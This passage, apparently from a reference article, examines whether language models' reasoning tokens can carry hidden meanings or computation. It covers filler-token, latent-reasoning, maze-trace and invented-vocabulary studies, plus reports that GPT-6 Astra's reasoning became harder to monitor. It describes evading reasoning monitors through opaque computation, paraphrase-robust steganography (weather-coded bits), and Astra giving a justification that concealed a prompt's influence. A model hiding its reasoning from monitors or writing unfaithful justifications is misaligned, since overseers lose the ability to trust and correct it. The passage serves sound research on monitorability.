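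### The same trace in two places

Because earlier vectors never change, a conclusion the model reaches late can't affect how it processed earlier text. In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) gave three large reasoning models long documents of up to several hundred thousand tokens, collected the reasoning from five attempts, and then ran each model again with that reasoning added to the input. They put the reasoning before the document in one version and after it in the other, with the question always at the end.

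Putting the reasoning before the input worked better than putting it after in 26 of 27 comparisons. The largest gains were in a task where the input is a long list of links between points and the model has to find every point with a link to a given one. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% of these exactly right on the first pass, 43.0% with its reasoning after the list, and 81.8% with the same reasoning before it. GLM-5.2 got 66.4%, 83.2% and 100%. Further tests with the DeepSeek model made it less likely that the gain came only from seeing its earlier answers or from having any reasoning-like text before the input.

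Zou and Tang explain the effect with an argument about memory. Suppose a reader goes once through a long list of moves between 1,024 squares and has to name the final square. A reader who knows the starting square only has to remember the current one, which takes 10 bits. A reader who learns the starting square at the end may have to remember where each of the 1,024 possible starts would lead, which takes 10,240 bits. With 2ᵇ squares, the two readers need *b* bits and up to *b* × 2ᵇ bits. This is a worst case for a reader with a small memory, whereas a transformer keeps vectors for every token. Zou and Tang also say that their formal tasks are not literal models of real tasks.

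In the experiment, the same reasoning text helped the model much more in one position than in the other, so the words alone don't determine how the model uses the text. But this isn't evidence that the text has a second meaning. Notes on a long document are also more useful to a person who reads them before rereading the document than after, though their meaning is the same either way. The result does show that the state is the whole sequence in order, including the question and any documents, and not just the reasoning tokens.

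### Designs that pass on more than tokens

The first premise depends on the model's design, and some designs violate it. The clearest case is latent reasoning, in which the model passes hidden vectors from one step to the next instead of words. Coconut, a method from Meta that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, feeds the last layer's output vector back in as the next input without choosing a token. That vector then passes through all the layers again, whereas an ordinary transformer can send a last-layer result back through them only as a written token. Redwood Research points out that 1,000 such steps would make the opaque depth 1,000 times that of a single pass.

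Latent reasoning also shows that the argument about the cache needs one more condition, which is that one pass over the tokens can recover everything the next step needs. Software can rebuild an ordinary cache in one pass of limited depth. It could also recompute Coconut's vectors from the question's tokens alone, but it would have to repeat every step in order.

Looped transformers do not by themselves break the premise. Raschka explains that in Nanbeige4.2-3B the second round through the layers produces different keys and values from the first, so the model keeps a separate cache for each round, as an ordinary model with twice as many layers would. Looping doubles the opaque depth, but tokens are still the only connection between one pass and the next.

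A looped model with a shared cache is different if the first loop at a new position can read what the last loop produced at earlier positions. Results that were never written in the text can then return to the lower layers, and the depth of the computation grows with the length of the text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing a cache between the model's two loops to save memory, but it performed worse, and they released the version with separate caches.

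| Design | What passes from step to step | Longest opaque stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | Tokens | One pass |
| *k* loops, separate caches | Tokens | *k* times as long |
| Loops with a shared cache | Tokens and results of later loops | Grows with the number of tokens |
| Latent reasoning over *n* steps | Hidden vectors | *n* times as long |

Some designs fall in between. Redwood Research considers Kimi-K3, a recent open-weight model, somewhat concerning because its layers carry a running summary from token to token, which appears to break with the premise. Redwood doesn't put it in the same class as latent reasoning, because an equivalent method computes each token directly from the earlier ones with only moderately more depth.

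### GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a public issue when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, treated the report as established and wrote that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. That describes latent reasoning across steps, but a looped model still writes reasoning tokens, and so does Astra. Raschka notes that adding ordinary layers also increases the hidden computation before each token. With either change, a model may need fewer written steps.

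OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation graph of its current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". An essay published before the release, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, infers that Astra has three or four loops, but this is a guess, and Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with more ordinary layers. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If Kahn's paraphrase is accurate, this is the closest OpenAI has come to confirming that it uses looping. Several of the critics Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. The essay raises a similar concern, that developers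 could increase the number of loops much more easily than they could add layers.

OpenAI did confirm that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and tries to determine what Astra did. The monitor did worse than it had with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when the comparison was limited to longer reasoning of equal length. In others it did not. For example, when a patient's opinion in the prompt influenced Astra's answers to health questions, the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

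Astra also relies less on reasoning text. The UK AI Security Institute had it answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It could solve half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes of difficulty, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the 30.9-minute figure could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

Extra depth could explain a jump of that size. The essay on Astra's architecture cites an estimate, which its author is not very confident in, that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double this time. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes just over three doublings, or about 2.3 times as many layers. Redwood Research thinks Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that this may have contributed significantly to the drop in monitorability. But better training could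 also let a model do more in one pass. Pachocki attributed the general decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture, without naming them.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it is confident that architectural changes didn't cause the shift in controllability, which is the model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. It says this only about controllability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported the claim without that limit, which made OpenAI's position sound firmer than it is. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that controllability rose together with the ability to answer without reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause.

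So far, the findings on Astra mostly concern computation that the text leaves out, rather than words with a second meaning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. In one system card example that could look like such hiding, Astra was asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else. It filled its reasoning with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question only asked for a name, which a large model can probably recall in a single pass without using the text, so the mug need not be a code for the answer.

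## What it would take for a model to read the words differently

Premise 2 of the dual-semantics argument is that a state's meaning to a process depends on how the process uses it. Premise 3 is that this use need not match the ordinary meaning. Both are easy to accept for the plus-ten program, because a programmer wrote the subtraction into it and can tell us what 24 stands for. Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, so we need a definition of meaning that doesn't depend on asking an author.

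The concept of an interpretation in logic covers part of what a different reading would take. Suber's *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem* defines an interpretation as a reading of marks on paper that makes them refer to particular objects, properties, relations and functions. More formally, according to Abbott and Hauser's *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (1995), an interpretation needs at least a collection of things, called the domain, and a function that assigns something in the domain to each content word. Further rules then determine when each sentence is true.

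An interpretation of reasoning tokens, then, is a rule that maps tokens to what they stand for. The ordinary rule maps "147" to the number 147. The plus-ten rule maps it to 137. A third rule maps it to 228, the value of the digits 1, 4 and 7 in base 13. A process can follow a rule without anyone understanding it. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, recalls typing a formula into a spreadsheet on an assistant's instructions without knowing that it added two numbers. So the dual-semantics claim doesn't depend on whether models understand anything.

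### Two ways to fix an interpretation

Philosophers have two main accounts of which rule is right for a given machine or mind. On the functional-role account, which Ned Block defended in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), a symbol's meaning depends on the part it plays in later processing. On the information account, it depends on what the symbol reliably carries information about.

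Robert Cummins's *Interpretational Semantics* shows how role can settle the matter for an adding machine. Physically, the machine only turns a series of button presses into a display. It counts as an adding machine because we can read the presses and the display as numbers in such a way that the display always stands for the sum. If *g* is what the device does and *I* is the interpretation, then

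*I*(*g*(presses)) = *n* + *m*,

where *n* and *m* are the numbers that *I* assigns to the presses. The same condition works for a program that writes its own state. The plus-ten program's numbers obey the Catalan rule only if we read each of them as ten less than it looks.

We have to name the operation on the right-hand side in advance. Otherwise we could pick any interpretation and then define an operation to fit it.

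A second example, which Rapaport takes from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, uses greatest common divisors. Suppose a machine receives "115" and "20" and writes "5". In base ten the answer is correct. In base 13 the same marks stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the answer is wrong. If the machine uses Euclid's method and shows its steps, an observer can distinguish the two readings before it writes the answer. The first two remainders are 15 and 5 in base ten but 5 and 1 in base 13, so a machine that writes "15" as its first remainder isn't taking remainders in base 13.

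*Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) summarizes the information account as the view that content is nothing more than causal or lawlike relations between words (or, roughly, brain states) and the world. On this account, "147" means 147 if the model writes it when, and because, the remainder is 147. Mistakes are a difficulty for the account, because if a model sometimes writes "174" when the remainder is 147, the token still stands for 174, as the error in the next line of the working will show.

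For reasoning tokens, either account alone would count too much as meaning. A model might write "wait" mostly after errors, even though its later passes don't use the word. The word would then carry information that a researcher could use to predict errors, but it would mean nothing to the model. The opposite case is the password from the discussion of Kambhampati and colleagues, a string that changes what the model does without standing for anything. For a token to have a second meaning, the choice of token has to vary with something about the problem, and later steps have to use that variation.

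### Why an alternative interpretation always exists

In "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), the philosopher Jerry Fodor compared a computer that simulates the Six Day War with one that simulates a game of chess. The two machines' internal histories would be "identical, step by step", in the words Rapaport quotes. A symbol that stands for a bishop in one machine might stand for a tank in the other, and nothing inside either machine would show which. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett describes Fodor's paper as an attack on AI in general and in particular on procedural semantics, the view that the meaning of an expression is the procedure a computer carries out with it.

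The example is plausible, since Rapaport cites a method for analyzing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. Such cases limit what internal role can establish. A model that works out 144 − 30 for a question about pens would do the same arithmetic for a question about shells. The connection to pens comes from the question, which people wrote, and the answer, which people will read. This kind of ambiguity matters little to someone checking the working, because 144 − 30 is 114 either way.

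Hilary Putnam went further in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), arguing that settling exactly when a sentence is true doesn't settle what its words refer to. Abbott and Hauser describe his example, which gives new meanings to "cat" and "mat" in "A cat is on a mat". If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. In all other situations, the definitions bring in quarks to make the sentence false. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the same situations as the original, even though its words sometimes refer to different things.

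Putnam also proved that such examples exist in general. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the simplest version of the proof. Let π be any one-for-one reshuffling of the objects in the world. Wherever a name referred to *x*, let it now refer to π(*x*), and let each predicate apply to π(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. Every sentence keeps its truth value, because the change to the predicates matches the change to the names.

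The reshuffling works on arithmetic too. If every numeral stands for a number ten lower than usual, so that "147" stands for 137, then the plus sign must stand for the operation *x* + *y* + 10, and the multiplication sign for (*x* + 10)(*y* + 10) − 10. The line "2 + 3 = 5" now means −8 − 7 + 10 = −5, which is still true. Every correct line in the worked example about 1071 and 462 stays correct in the same way.

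Any reasoning text therefore has a second interpretation under which the reasoning is just as good, so the existence of such an interpretation is not evidence about the model.

We might appeal to use here as well, by requiring that "cat" have the right causal connection to cats. Putnam anticipated this in a 1980 paper quoted by Abbott and Hauser, saying that a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory", since someone can reinterpret its words too. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The right interpretation has to conform to the constraint, but it doesn't have to make our statement of the constraint true. If causal connections fix reference, they do so whether or not anybody has described them, and however someone might reinterpret the description.

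Lewis preferred a different constraint, that some things are better candidates for reference than others. His example of a poor candidate was the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He thought candidates were better or worse by degree, and that this had to be weighed against how much of what we say comes out true. He accepted that some moderate indeterminacy would remain. According to PhilPapers, Putnam did not accept radical indeterminacy either. He wanted to show that a certain kind of realist could not avoid it.

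Working researchers face a smaller problem than Putnam did, because the question, the answer, addition and multiplication already have agreed meanings. Comparing rules is useful when they predict different things. Someone who knows the plus-ten program's code can predict the next number it will write, but a literal reader can't. The reshuffled arithmetic predicts exactly the same tokens as ordinary arithmetic, so it redescribes the model without changing what we expect of it. A second meaning is worth claiming only if it predicts the model's behavior better than the ordinary one does.

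### Text and state as two roles

Levy and colleagues hold that text and state are different kinds of thing that use the same symbols. A state, in their sense, is partial, serves the next step instead of recording the past, and is meant for use by whatever created it.

A carried digit in long multiplication has all of these properties. To multiply 46 by 8, a child works out 6 × 8 = 48, writes 8 and carries 4. The next step is 4 × 8 + 4 = 36, and the result is 368. The carried 4 is there for the next step and leaves out the 48 it came from. The child would have carried the same 4 after 5 × 8 = 40. If somebody changes it to 5, the result becomes 378. Yet a teacher watching reads the 4 as four tens, and so does the child, whose reading of the digit is what makes it work as state.

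This suggests that the same thing can be both text and state, just as a train ticket can also be a bookmark. The two roles can be independent. The ticket keeps a reader's place whatever is printed on it, and filler tokens might similarly help a model regardless of their meaning. But the carried digit works as state only because of what it means as text. Knowing that a reasoning token serves as state doesn't show which case it resembles, so the distinction between text and state doesn't support the claim that the token means one thing to the reader and another to the model.

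Levy and colleagues also call the double reading a novel phenomenon in human experience, unlike ordinary ambiguity. There are several precedents:

- **Turing's tape.** The Turing machine, a mathematical model of computation from 1936, keeps all its working on a tape of written symbols. Rapaport asks whether the tape is the machine's internal memory or its input and output, and observes that it certainly looks like both. Anyone can read the answer, because the memory is in plain view. Turing designed these machines to simulate human computers, the people who did calculations for a living.
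- **Private shorthand.** Someone who writes "milk" on a hand as a reminder to phone a sister who keeps cows has produced a word that strangers will read as a shopping note. The writer will use it to do something else.
- **Source code.** In "A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints" (2020), Casalnuovo and colleagues describe program code as having two channels. One specifies what the computer executes, and the other consists of names and comments that help people to understand it. Computers ignore the second channel, while programmers read both. If a programmer renames the variable "remainder" to "total", the program runs exactly as before and misleads the next person to read it.

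Computer scientists have also long given a program two kinds of meaning. Rohit Parikh's *Language as Social Software* contrasts the denotational semantics of a high-level programming language with the operational semantics of machine language. Roughly, the first is what a program stands for, such as a function from inputs to outputs, and the second is what the machine does step by step. Parikh compares this pair with a theory of meaning for a natural language and the behavior of its speakers. In programming, a mismatch between the two kinds of meaning is a bug, which someone can find by comparing both with a written specification.

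Reasoning tokens are new in that they lack any such specification. A programming language has a manual that lists which characters the computer ignores, and the person with "milk" on one hand can explain it. Nobody can look up which features of a reasoning token a model uses, and the same word may serve both channels at once. This practical difficulty is a good reason for researchers to run experiments, but it doesn't require a new kind of entity.

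### A test on three lines of arithmetic

Suppose that a school buys 6 boxes of 24 pens, keeps 30 pens for the office and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. A model has to say how many pens each class gets, and it writes:

1. 6 × 24 = 144, so the school has 144 pens.
2. 144 − 30 = 114, so 114 pens are left.
3. The three classes share these 114 pens equally.

The correct answer is 38. Before the model gives it, a researcher edits the three lines and then makes the model answer at once, so that it can't redo the working in new tokens. The researcher can try four edits. The first rewords the lines, for example to "Taking away 30 leaves 114". The second changes all three 114s to 120. The third replaces the lines with random words totalling the same number of tokens, and the fourth deletes the lines.

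The table gives what each hypothesis about the three lines predicts. It is this reference's own construction and not a published test.

| Hypothesis | Reword | Change 114 to 120 | Replace with noise | Delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary meaning: the model uses the lines as a reader would | 38 | 40 | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Consistent code: the lines carry information under another rule | Wrong, if the code depends on the wording | Whatever the code's rule gives | Often wrong | Often wrong |
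| Mere filler: only the extra positions help | 38 | 38 | 38 | Often wrong |
| Unused text: the model doesn't need the lines | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

No single column distinguishes all four hypotheses. Rewording doesn't change the answer under three of them, so a model that gives the same answer after rewording might be using the ordinary meaning or ignoring the text. Only deletion distinguishes filler from unused text. Changing the value is the most informative edit, because a model that uses the ordinary meaning should answer 40, a specific wrong answer it is unlikely to reach by accident.

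The problem also has to be hard enough that the model usually gets it wrong when it can't write any working. Otherwise, the edits aren't informative. A leading model could work out 38 in a single pass, and then the last row would be true simply because the model didn't need the written working.

Even then, some results have more than one explanation. If the model still answers 38 after the change to 120, it may have ignored the number, or it may have read 120 correctly and noticed that 144 − 30 is not 120. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by changing a value the model can't check, such as a figure from an outside database. If noise makes the model fail, the noise may have been a distraction. Researchers can test for this by putting the same noise in front of easy problems, where the model needs no working, and seeing whether it fails there too.

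A failure after rewording doesn't establish a code either. The rewording may have dropped something that mattered in plain English, or the model may have needed the exact phrase even though it encoded nothing extra. To show that there is a code, researchers would have to state its rule and use it to predict the effect of edits they haven't tried. For example, if a model had come to write "are left" when the next division comes out even and "remain" when it doesn't, changing "are left" to "remain" in line 2 should make it report some pens left over. The same change should cause the same kind of error in other problems. Errors that follow the rule, unlike scattered ones, would be strong evidence for a second meaning.

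The rule also has to be simpler than the problem. Someone could say that line 2 stands for whatever number gives the right answer when divided by three. That rule fits every problem, but only because the person applying it has already done the calculation.

The hypotheses apply to individual tokens, not whole texts. In a single trace, 114 could have its ordinary meaning, "so" could be filler and "are left" could be a signal. Editing all three at once would show only their combined effect, so a full test has to edit each one separately.

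### When the code is in the concepts

Rewording removes a code only if the code depends on the choice of words. Redwood Research describes a harder case, in which a model reasons with the contents of its words but secretly reinterprets those contents, so that "good" means "bad". A rewriter might change "this is a good plan" to "this plan is sound". If the model has reversed the whole concept, it reverses "sound" too, so its reasoning would be unaffected and it would pass any paraphrase test despite meaning the opposite of what it wrote.

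The model's answers and actions keep their ordinary meaning, so this reversal differs from Putnam's harmless reshuffling. A model that praises bad plans in its reasoning but still gives its user good advice has to undo the reversal before it answers. A researcher could detect the reversal with an edit like the change from 114 to 120, by changing "good" to "bad" in the reasoning and checking whether the model becomes more likely to recommend the plan.

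Redwood Research calls a very sophisticated reinterpretation of this kind a semantic automorphism of English, and thinks a model is unlikely to stumble on one. An automorphism maps a structure onto itself and preserves all its relations. For example, the complex numbers have an automorphism that swaps *i* and −*i*. Both square to −1, and if someone swaps them throughout a correct piece of algebra, every line stays correct. The only automorphism of the whole numbers leaves every number in place. If "×" stands for multiplication, "1" has to stand for 1, because 1 is the only number that leaves every number unchanged when multiplied by it. If "+" stands for addition, "2" has to stand for 1 + 1, and so on up to 147. A private code for numerals would therefore have to change the meaning of the operations too, or the written working would look wrong, as the plus-ten program's does.

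English has a few pairs of words that can almost be swapped. Someone could exchange "left" and "right" in most descriptions of a room if they also exchanged "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", and only facts such as the position of the heart would cause trouble. "Good" and "bad" are much harder to swap. People seek good things and avoid bad ones, and they reward good acts and apologize for bad ones, so a consistent reversal would have to change all of these together. Even Putnam's example had to reinterpret "cat" and "mat" at the same time, and Abbott and Hauser doubt that it could work with only one of them.

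Redwood Research doesn't explain why such a scheme would be hard to stumble on, but the way training works suggests a reason. Reinforcement learning starts from the ordinary relations between words that the network learned in pretraining and changes the network in small steps. A model that had reversed "good" but not yet "avoid" or "better" would reason worse than one that had reversed nothing, and it would have to get through that stage without any reward for doing so. A single-phrase code such as "are left" is much easier to learn, but rewording destroys it.

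The argument is weaker for concepts with few connections to anything else. Swapping the labels "option A" and "option B", for example, would disrupt little else. The argument also applies only to codes that arise by accident. Redwood Research points out that someone could train a small separate model to embed arbitrary bits in ordinary sentences in a way that survives paraphrasing. A crude version might mention sunny weather for 1 and rain for 0, and the message would survive any rewording that kept the weather the same.

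## Intermediate tokens that help without saying anything to a reader

Models sometimes answer better after producing text that tells a reader nothing about the problem. Such text could be a private code, filler or unused. Few researchers designed their experiments to distinguish these possibilities, though the results often rule out one or two.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group bases much of its case against treating these tokens as thoughts on a maze experiment. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a path from start to goal on a 30-by-30 grid with walls. They used the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with its vocabulary cut to 944 tokens and its weights randomly initialized.

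Before giving a path, the models wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search method. A\* keeps an open list of squares to examine and a closed list of squares it has finished with. At each step it takes the open square with the smallest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). The line "close 1 3 c0 c3" means that A\* has finished with the starting square, which is 0 steps from the start and at least 3 from the goal. The line "create 1 4 c1 c2" then adds the neighboring square (1, 4) to the open list, at 1 step from the start and at least 2 from the goal.

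Each line has an exact meaning, so a program can check a trace by carrying out its operations in order. Valmeekam and colleagues' program rejects the whole trace if any step enters a wall or closes a square that isn't on the open list, or if the trace never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. The model's path counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

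They then built a second training set with the same mazes and correct paths, but gave each maze the trace of a different maze. They trained models on 500,000 examples of each kind and tested them on 1,000 mazes of each of several types. "Tree" and "corridor" mazes have no loops, but corridor mazes have longer passages. "Caves" have open chambers, and "scattered" grids have randomly placed walls. The last column of the table is for the models trained on correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

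| Trained on | Tested on | Correct paths, no traces | Correct paths, correct traces | Correct paths, swapped traces | Correct paths with a valid trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | Tree | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 97.7% |
| Tree | Corridor | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 92.0% |
| Tree | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | – |
| Scattered | Scattered | – | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| Scattered | Tree | – | 40.8% | 45.8% | 89.0% |
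| Scattered | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% | 85.2% |

Models trained on tree mazes did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones. Models trained on mazes with scattered walls did much better with swapped traces in some tests, and this advantage held up when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting weights.

Even the models that learned from correct traces sometimes produced a correct path after a faulty trace. In a separate run, 87.9% of the correct paths had valid traces on mazes about as hard as those in training, but only 51.8% did on the hardest mazes. These models hadn't learned A\* as a general method either. On 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space, one of them found a path in only 5. The validity test is strict, though, and malformed lines were a common fault, so an invalid trace may be mostly right.

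With 50,000 tree mazes, accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, to 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all of them were swapped, it rose again to at least the level of the model trained only on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues take this U-shaped curve to mean that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to copy the path from a trace that always fits the maze, or to ignore the contents of a trace that never does. With a mixture, it has to detect which kind of trace it has just written.

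Reinforcement learning then produced more correct paths but did not make the traces more valid. The model trained on swapped traces of tree mazes went from 83.3% to 99.5% correct paths, still with no valid traces. The model trained on correct traces of scattered walls went from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. With three quarters of the traces swapped, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2% and the share with valid traces fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. This is good evidence for Levy and colleagues' claim that rewarding correct answers does not keep the intermediate tokens true.

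The result with swapped traces is poor evidence for a private code. Shuffling the traces removed any connection between a trace and its maze, so a model that learns this data well will write a trace for some other maze, regardless of which maze it is given. The errors fit this explanation. In the model trained on swapped traces of tree mazes, 59% of the traces failed by closing a square that wasn't on the open list, typically because they began from the wrong start, and 31% failed by entering a wall. Text that doesn't vary with the problem can't carry information about it, so these traces were probably meaningless to the model too, at least before reinforcement learning.

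The long trace may still have helped as filler, by giving the network more positions at which to work on the maze. Or the benefit may have come from training. A swapped trace is still a proper A\* trace of a real maze, with thousands of tokens about which squares connect, and a model could learn something general about grids by predicting it. So the experiment doesn't show that any text would have helped. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to delete or replace the trace just before the model gives its path, because comparing models with different training can't distinguish them.

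### Dots, counting and lists of animals

Filler tokens have neither the form nor the content of reasoning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, a puzzle in which the model has to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of ten in every digit place. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. With 12 three-digit numbers, a model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, which was near chance, while a model with a row of dots before the answer was right every time.

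The dots let the network work in parallel. Twelve numbers form 66 pairs, and different dots can hold the sums of different pairs in their hidden vectors. The next layer can then check whether a third number completes each pair. In a version with 14 numbers and 184 dots, the model reached 98% accuracy with only the first 60% of the dots, or about 110. That fits this method, since 14 numbers form 91 pairs.

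The model had to learn to use the dots from examples, half of which included the sums of all the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71%. When they trained it on written working in which later steps depended on earlier ones, eight of nine runs failed to benefit from dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, didn't benefit from filler either. William Merrill, one of the three researchers, later told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful".

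Some more recent models can use filler without special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 large models from American and Chinese companies. Each model saw ten solved examples with filler before the answers, then a new question followed by the same filler, and had to answer immediately. When the filler was a count from 1 to 100, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic with several operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on the arithmetic. Several other models gained nothing, and GPT-5.5 scored almost 100% even without filler.

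They give 13 points as the largest improvement. They also report a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure is unreliable. Opus 4.6 often reasoned in words despite instructions not to, and they discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, colors, and nonsense strings. The best kind depended on the model, the task, and the number of examples in the prompt. The fillers that gave Qwen3-235B its lowest multiplication accuracy with no examples helped it most with ten. For Qwen3.5-397B, a list of animals reduced multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero because the model wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

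So the choice of tokens affects the model, but it doesn't give the tokens a second meaning. Each list was the same for every question, so "wolf" couldn't stand for one carried digit in one problem and a different one in the next. The list is more like the password in the earlier comparison.

Baherwani and colleagues examined the filler positions inside Qwen3-235B while it counted the variables in short pieces of code. Filler made of animal names helped a lot in this task, and Fibonacci numbers helped little. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the correct answer from hidden vectors, on the average vector over the filler. At layer 75 of 94, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% with no filler, where chance was 20%.

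The researchers then copied vectors from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers, a technique called activation patching. Copying them at one of the tested layers between 0 and 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying at layer 70 or later made the model slightly worse, and copying at a single position had no useful effect. The benefit therefore begins in the early layers and is spread over the whole list. But the early vectors may steer later computation without holding any results themselves.

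They don't attribute the whole gain to extra computation because of another test, in which they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so that no work on the question could happen there. Accuracy on multiplication without examples was 60.7%, almost the same as the 60.9% with unblocked filler and still above the 57.3% without filler. Adding tokens also moves the answer further from the question and changes how the network distributes its attention, and some effect of that kind must explain the improvement in this case.

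### What the dots contain

In other tasks, the network does use the filler positions to work on the question. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, problems with a clear intermediate result. In one, *ab* = 51, *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and the model has to find 3*da* − 79. The intermediate result is *da* = 81, and the answer is 164. Filler raised accuracy on problems like this from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. A later reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, improved even when it wrote the filler itself.

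They read the hidden vectors with the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into token probabilities, a step the model normally performs only after the last layer. When the task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both numbers were usually still there, but the sum was missing.

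Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the numbers that the lens finds. They took two questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died, and copied the stored keys and values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens in the second run, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the problems with two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the lens most often found the first number had 93% of the effect of copying all of them. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect.

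Both runs contained the same dots, but the transplant changed the answer because the vectors at those positions differed. The information was in the vectors, not in the choice of token, so an outsider who tried to decode the dots as symbols would not find it. This is a real case of what happened at the line break in the three-layer example.

The vectors, though, were quite readable. Brauer and colleagues collected the tokens that the lens detected most strongly across the filler and asked another language model what the first model had been working on. Without seeing the question, this second model named the correct intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. But the researchers chose problems whose intermediate results were single numbers or names, and a plan or an intention would be harder to find this way.

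### An invented vocabulary

A model can also learn to use different tokens that have no ordinary meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens, named with letters, to the vocabularies of existing models. They trained the models to write sequences of up to 128 of these tokens instead of reasoning in words. For one problem about a car journey, the sequence begins C, AE, F, A, BB, D.

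At first the new tokens had random vectors, so the model couldn't do anything useful with them. The training had three parts:

1. The model received a question, a worked solution in words, a string of the new tokens, and the answer. At the new tokens, the network could attend to the written solution, but at the answer it could not. Anything in the solution that helped with the answer had to pass through the vectors at the new tokens.
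2. The model wrote new tokens from the question alone, and the researchers trained it on those tokens together with the correct answer. They alternated between this part and the first for three rounds.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded token sequences that led to good answers, as judged by another language model.

Qwen3-8B then scored 90.8% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems and wrote 144 tokens on average, including the answer. The same model, trained comparably to reason in words, scored 92.6% and wrote 1,671 tokens. A version with a single repeated pause token scored 78.6%, below the original model's 82.4%.

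The savings were smaller on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The model scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% when it reasoned in words, but it wrote 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those could come from the new vocabulary. The rest were ordinary text that came afterward, and the model may have done most of its reasoning there.

The choice and order of the tokens do seem to matter. When the researchers shuffled the new tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, almost back to where the model had started. When they cut the sequence off after 32 tokens, it fell to 84.6%. Performance also tended to improve as the vocabulary grew from 1 token to 64, and then leveled off or declined. If only the extra positions helped, a larger vocabulary should make no difference.

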